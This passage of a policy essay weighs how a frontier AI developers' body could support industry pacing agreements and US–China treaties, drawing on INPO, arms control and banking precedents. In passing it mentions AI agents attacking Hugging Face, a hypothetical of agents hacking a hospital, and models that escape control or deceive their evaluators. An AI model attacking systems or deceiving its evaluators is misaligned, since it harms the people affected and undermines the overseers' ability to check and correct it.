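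| INPO | 26 utilities, every US operator | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Usually, through regular inspections of known sites | The NRC could close a plant, and the insurer could cancel its cover | Much safer plants, though the NRC deserves some of the credit |
| Gene synthesis consortium | 5 founders, 23 members by 2022 | Moderate | Sometimes, since anyone can place a test order | Weak | Most of the market screens, but an attacker can go elsewhere |
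| Ozone producers | 5 in the United States | Strong | Usually, through production reports and air measurements | US regulation, then a treaty with trade bans | Almost complete phase-out, required by law |

Frontier AI has few companies, as the more successful cases did. Five American developers should find it easier to meet and watch one another than 26 utilities did. But the gene synthesis consortium also began with five companies, and its small size did not solve the problem of companies that stayed outside it. INPO could ignore foreign utilities because they could not take its members' customers, whereas an AI developer in China could take customers from American developers while they paused.

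The evidence on shared reputation is mixed. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy. AI may be becoming such an industry. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the nonprofits that sued in November to freeze AI development named five companies, not just OpenAI. That gives the others a reason to care about OpenAI's safety. However, AI companies also compete on their reputations for safety, and Anthropic has attracted researchers who thought it more careful than its rivals. By contrast, most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping one another.

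A bad reputation can also lead an industry to improve its image instead of its conduct. King and Lenox make this point about the chemical companies, which mainly wanted to regain the public's trust. A trade association may be able to change public opinion without reducing pollution, whereas a village that overfishes will run out of fish whatever people think of it.

How easily others could detect a breach depends on what the AI companies agree to. Evaluators could check a halt in training much as INPO checks a reactor. A promise to manage risks responsibly would be closer to the codes of Responsible Care, and a company could claim to comply without changing what it does. Even a limit on training would be harder to police than a limit on CFCs, because air measurements can reveal secret CFC production but not training in a secret data centre.

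The outside threats to frontier AI developers in late 2026 look more like those in the weaker cases. The chemical industry also feared new laws after Bhopal, but that threat applied to everyone and did little to make any one member follow the codes. INPO's members, by contrast, knew that a bad report on one plant could lead the NRC to close it. The US government showed in June that it could freeze one company's models, but it was not acting on an industry body's findings. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would come closer to the NRC's power if a developers' body could report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department.

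These programmes differ most clearly from an AI agreement over pacing, because none of them asked companies to stop improving their main product. Safety at a nuclear plant often pays for itself, because a reactor that doesn't break down produces more electricity to sell. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by 2010. The CFC producers could sell substitutes. An AI developer could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but nothing would replace the lead it hoped to gain from its next model. INPO is therefore a better precedent for inspecting AI companies and sharing incident reports than for slowing the companies down.

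INPO also had years to establish its authority. The utilities founded it only after an accident had frightened them, and it had existed for a little over eight years when Peach Bottom's managers were removed. If Amodei is right about how soon AI agents could become dangerous, a developers' body won't have that long.

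## What a developers' body would change in international agreements

American utilities could make their reactors safer without foreign cooperation, but an AI pause of more than a few months would also require Chinese developers to stop. SAFA could not arrange that by itself. Its members could sign a contract with a Chinese company, but only states can make a treaty, and each state then has to make the companies in its territory comply.

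The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, for example, requires each member to forbid chemical weapons work by anyone in its territory and to let international inspectors into private chemical plants. In 1998 Congress made it illegal for an American company to turn the inspectors away.

A pacing treaty would probably need a similar law. Two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty, but even then American courts can't enforce many treaties until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Without such a law, the United States could promise China that no American company would train a model above a certain size, then struggle to stop a company that did. The United States would still have broken the treaty, because under international law a state can't use gaps in its own laws as an excuse.

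### How companies affect what a government can promise

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains with other governments at one level and, at the other, has to win approval at home from groups such as legislators and powerful industries. Putnam called the set of agreements that those groups would accept the negotiator's win-set. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

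Suppose China will halt its large training runs only if its inspectors can visit American data centres at least 10 times a year. Suppose also that the US government needs its developers' support to get a treaty through the Senate, and that the developers would accept up to 15 visits. The two countries could then agree on any number from 10 to 15. If the developers feared for their trade secrets and would accept only 8, the countries could not reach a deal, even if both presidents wanted one.

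An organised industry can make an international agreement easier to reach. The trade association behind Responsible Care advised American negotiators on the Chemical Weapons Convention, helped work out how inspectors could visit a plant without learning its secrets, and urged the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so by 74 votes to 26. SAFA could play the same role in an agreement on data centres. If it designed inspections that showed whether computers were training a model without revealing how, its members might tolerate 20 visits.

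Industry can also make an agreement harder to reach. In the 1990s governments began negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none, and American drug companies objected that inspectors might expose their trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly for that reason, and the convention still has no inspectors.

Putnam noticed that a large win-set can weaken a negotiator. If China knows that American companies would accept 20 visits, it can hold out for 20. A negotiator who can truthfully say that her companies will accept no more than 12 may get 12. Companies therefore have a reason to sound less flexible than they are, and their government may not mind.

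Putnam also distinguished governments that break an agreement on purpose from those that break it because they can't get their own side to go along, which he called involuntary defection. A developers' body could make involuntary defection less likely. If each member had given it a clear mandate, it could tell the government's negotiator what the companies would accept before she signed.

But such a body could become a veto player, a party whose consent a deal requires. If the government would sign nothing that SAFA opposed, and SAFA decided unanimously, its least willing member would set the limit on what the United States could offer China. Companies can block things without such a body, as the reported telephone calls to the president in August showed. A government would still be wise to consult SAFA without promising to follow its advice. It could also win over a reluctant company with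 a concession, such as protection from antitrust suits.

In September 2026, the biggest American obstacle to an international AI agreement was the president. Altman and Amodei asked the United Nations Security Council for shared rules on 23 September. The next morning, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). In Putnam's theory, a negotiator who dislikes a deal can refuse it even if everybody at home would accept it.

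### An agreement that gives developers no seat

Four designs for an international agreement give developers very different parts.

| Design | Who decides | What developers do | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on superintelligence | The US and China, later joined by others | Obey | Sanctions, and loss of chips |
| Amodei's global step | Democratic governments and China | Supply evidence and help with verification | Not settled |
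| G7 standards | Governments, companies and civil society | Help write the standards | National law |
| Middle-power coalition | The governments of large markets | Pass tests to be allowed to sell | Loss of those markets |

The first comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to stop companies from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council, which would be kept small so that it could change the rules quickly.

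The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover training runs like those behind some models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

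To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips anywhere else. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden group could evade the monitoring fairly easily, but at that speed it would have trouble completing a banned run.

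A limit on computing power would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with less of it. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. This would subject many of the developers' employees to inspection.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, cost the industry money and risk leaking secrets, and that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, under pressure from sanctions if necessary.

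Under this design, a developers' body would have no vote and could not bargain over whether to stop. It could still affect whether the Senate approved the treaty. Governments would also need people who know how companies train models, and most of those people work for the companies.

### Amodei's four levels

Amodei's global step has four levels, so governments could start with something easy. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* notes that he considers agreement on a pause unlikely. He described a similar progression at the Security Council, where countries would first agree on small things, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, then set up a global system of alerts.

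Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that nothing can measure how fast AI improves itself, whereas satellites can count missiles. Amodei concedes that companies might get around limits on what goes into training.

The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union then fitted several warheads to each missile. AI developers could respond similarly to a limit on computing power by finding more efficient ways to train models.

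Amodei also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls and preserve as large a lead over China as possible. This makes sense if American companies need that lead to slow down. But Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests at the September summit, so Amodei would withhold one of the few things that might persuade China to accept a limit.

Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. He wants the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only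 as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

A developers' body might be most useful for that opening pause. China would have little reason to take the pause seriously if Google and OpenAI stopped while Meta and SpaceX carried on.

### Industry standards that governments enforce

The leaders of several AI companies met heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Hassabis proposed a standards body led by the United States that would work closely with other democracies. Altman told the governments not to hand over their responsibilities to companies like his. Brookings, which receives donations from Google and Meta, thought the companies mainly wanted to avoid different rules in every country. It still urged the G7 to accept their offer if the standards were enforceable. It wanted the standards to cover how the companies treat competitors and customers, as well as technical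 matters.

The precedents for a developers' body come from banking. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF can't fine anyone, but its members assess one another's laws, and it publishes a list of countries that fall seriously short of its standards. Banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with those countries, which then find it harder to trade and borrow.

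The other precedent is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Central bank governors founded it in 1974, although Brookings dates it to the 2008 financial crisis. Its third set of rules, Basel III, followed that crisis. The rules set how much capital banks need to survive losses. The committee has no legal power, so each member has to put the rules into its own law.

Banks can weaken the Basel Committee's rules when a country adopts them, even though they don't sit on the committee. In 2023 American regulators proposed a final part of Basel III that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19%. The banks campaigned against it, and a year later the official in charge said a new version would raise them by 9%. AI developers could likewise accept a standard at a summit and then weaken it by fighting the law that would give it effect.

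SAFA could fit into this design fairly easily. Its members could draft tests and formats for incident reports, a committee of public officials could approve or change them, and each government could make them compulsory. China is not in the G7, but its absence need not be permanent. It joined FATF in 2007 and the Basel Committee in 2009, long after both had written their first rules.

### Market access as leverage

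Countries without a leading developer could still set conditions for selling AI to their citizens. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union act together. A company would have to test its models before release and accept independent audits, or lose access to all those markets. The countries would also share laboratories and a system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want a common plan ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

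Acting together matters because a company could leave a small market. If the tests cost it $1 billion a year, it might give up a country that brings in $300 million, but probably not a group of countries that brings in $8 billion. Each government would be tempted to admit an untested model if its neighbours had access to a better one, so the group would need some way to hold its own members to the agreement.

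The middle powers have little computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. But a few of the middle powers make products that every developer needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with those chips. A threat to withhold this equipment could affect a model that a company used only internally, whereas a market ban would not.

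That threat would worry many of the same countries. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny others technology, and Sinha points out that anything that slows China would also slow India, which is in third place.

A developers' body could help the coalition by issuing one certificate that every government accepted, which would cost a company less than passing a dozen national tests. But governments short of specialists might accept the certificate without checking it, which would let the body's member companies decide who could sell in those countries.

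### Who could speak for Chinese developers

China already has an organisation through which its developers make joint commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect their data and equipment, tell people more about their models, and study the risks of frontier AI. The commitments resemble those from Seoul, but they do not include a promise to stop work on a model that proves too dangerous. Companies that break the commitments face no penalty.

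The Alliance is closer to the state than SAFA would be. Several ministries backed its creation in 2017, and a research institute under the industry ministry runs its daily work. The Alliance could probably tell American developers what Chinese companies find practical, but it would be very unlikely to accept a limit on training that the government had not approved.

If the Chinese government ordered a pause, that order might protect Chinese developers who coordinated through an industry body from the antitrust suits that American developers fear. Chinese vitamin C manufacturers made a similar argument after buyers sued them in an American court in 2005 for fixing prices and restricting exports. The manufacturers said their government had required this, and China's commerce ministry told the court that it supervised the chamber of commerce through which they had coordinated. In 2021 a federal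 appeals court ordered the case dismissed because Chinese and American law conflicted.

The Chinese government can already examine the country's AI developers closely. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains that companies must register most new public models and pass a series of tests before release. The analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms. These powers apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, so they may not cover a model used only inside a company. A Chinese standards committee has also published guidance that lists recursive self-improvement and models that deceive their evaluators as risks, but the guidance isn't binding and doesn't place outside evaluators inside developers.

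It is unclear whether Beijing wants to slow its companies down. According to Chan, Chinese officials and developers think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, partly because they have less computing power. They worry more about political unrest, and the companies are trying to go faster to catch up. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that on 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", and that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

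The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* traces official contacts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents said that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the one in Geneva.

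Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei welcomed it in November as a hotline for reporting incidents. Bishop, who wrote his proposal with the AI model Astra, would go further by having Bessent and He lead quarterly meetings in a neutral country, with working groups continuing between meetings.

Companies would have to supply much of the information shared through such a channel. If OpenAI's agents hacked a Chinese hospital, OpenAI would probably know before the US Treasury did. A developers' body could agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly members must report one, and the Alliance could do the same in China. This would be a fairly modest task, and neither side would have to trust the other's companies with secrets.

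In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 members, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization promises developing countries a share in AI, which may appeal to them more than a Western plan to restrain AI.

### Four ways a race between two countries can go

A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, models a race between a leader and a laggard. According to Sinha, its four variables are the gap between the two, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Different values of these variables lead to four outcomes.

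| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race |

The trust problem is much like a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, so better verification could be enough to produce a pause. The subversion problem needs a different remedy because the laggard already knows that the leader has stopped. According to Sinha, raising the laggard's estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be solves this problem in the model, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

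A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the leader has paused, and the laggard thinks it has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 10 if it races. It also thinks racing carries a 15% risk of losing control, which it counts as a loss of 20. Racing is then worth 5 − 3, or 2, so the laggard races. If it came to believe that the risk was 30%, racing would be worth −1 and it would stop. If it still believed the risk was 15%, export controls that lowered its chance of winning to 40% would leave racing worth 1. Only controls strict enough to push that chance below 30% would make it stop.

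A bigger prize also makes racing more attractive. If the laggard thought winning was worth 20 instead of 10, it would race even at a 30% risk. Sinha quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins". Remarks like that make an agreement harder to reach if Chinese officials believe them.

Sinha thinks Amodei's September essay assumes Subversion but spends three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents. Developers could do more about sharing information, because they have most of the evidence that AI systems can escape control. But Chinese officials who suspect American companies of exaggerating won't accept a press release. Tests that Chinese researchers could repeat on their own models would be more convincing, and a developers' body could publish them without revealing how its members train their models.

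### What one government can check in another country

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each could detect tests in the first three places from a distance, while underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. Governments that don't trust one another tend to ban what they can detect, and many of the things an AI agreement might forbid are hard to detect.

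| Commitment | How another government could check it | How well this would work |
|---|---|---|
| Build no more giant data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, chip sales | Fairly well |
| Stop large training runs at known sites | Inspectors, or devices on the chips | Well with access, poorly without it |
| Keep no large groups of chips elsewhere | Sales records, spies, surprise inspections | Better for large groups than small ones |
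| Report serious incidents | Victims, employees, the press | Poorly if the incident stayed inside a company |
| Do no research on more efficient training | Interviews and whistleblowers | Poorly |
| Limit the pace of self-improvement | A company's internal data | Poorly, since nobody has a precise measure |

Access matters most for the second row. As Sinha notes, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's data and staff, could not measure the company's pace precisely. A foreign inspector would have less access and probably less cooperation.

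The US government has already made a private company host a rival state's inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors spent years at the gates of a plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the company Hercules, checking that no banned missiles left it. American inspectors did the same at a state factory in Votkinsk. But those inspectors were looking for large objects on lorries and trains, and an AI model can be sent out of a building over a cable.

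Anthropic has pointed out that such regimes took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* lists time first among five obstacles to AI arms control. A developers' body could save some of that time by testing verification methods on its own members before any treaty existed. If Google could verify, without learning OpenAI's training methods, that OpenAI had stopped a training run, governments could build on the procedure it used.

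China would still want to do its own checks, because it would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies. American officials would likewise have little reason to rely on the Alliance. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the United States and China each carry out their own checks in addition to those of the coalition's technical staff.

### When the limits should end

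Governments might agree to a limit more readily if they knew how they would get out of it. In the July 2026 workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single state could leave.

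Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model. He would raise the cap in stages, and wants the condition for each increase to track the real danger, leave states enough freedom, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties, in that order of importance. These aims conflict. A two-year wait is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Requiring that researchers have learned to control AI would track the danger, but governments might never agree on whether they have.

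A fixed time limit also lets companies prepare for its end. If they kept buying chips during a two-year limit, they could start much larger training runs the day it expired. They would also lobby against renewal.

Governments could appoint a panel of experts to decide when it is safe to continue AI development. But the experts might care mostly about extinction while a government cared about unemployment, or they might be more cautious than the governments that appointed them. Some states would refuse to join on those terms. The panel could instead set narrower technical problems that researchers had to solve first, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs.

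Finke recommends an agreement that runs for a fixed period, during which a new organisation founded at the start would work out the conditions for raising the cap. A state could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances, for instance if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up.

He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members who saw an outsider starting to build one could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 72% of the notice periods were at least that long.

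It would be unsafe to let developers leave their own agreement sooner than their government could leave the treaty. If SAFA's members had to give only 90 days' notice, China might still be bound by the treaty for a month after those members had resumed, unless American law held them to the treaty's longer notice period.

Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions for raising the cap whether or not the danger has passed. Anthropic's experiment with weak models supervising stronger ones shows how this could happen, since its results did not carry over well to full-size models. The new organisation would need the developers' specialists to spot such problems. It could borrow them, as INPO borrows engineers from utilities, and leave the decision on raising the cap to people who would not profit from it.

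### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies can also sign the same promises in several countries without waiting for a treaty. In early December 2026, developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had brought them together two months earlier. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit focused on UK-US relations, drafted the text. The signatories promise to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep them under human control and protect the environment.

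Two months is very fast by treaty standards, and Microsoft signed even though it had stayed out of the White House Accord. But LaCasse names no Chinese developer among the signatories and says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The principles do not limit the pace of development.

Broad wording probably helped. In Washington in September, Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control, so China might endorse much of the same language. The companies and governments could all agree on that sentence while disagreeing about whether a model that runs experiments overnight is under human control. A developers' body could propose an answer for its members, but it would bind China only if the Chinese government accepted it too.
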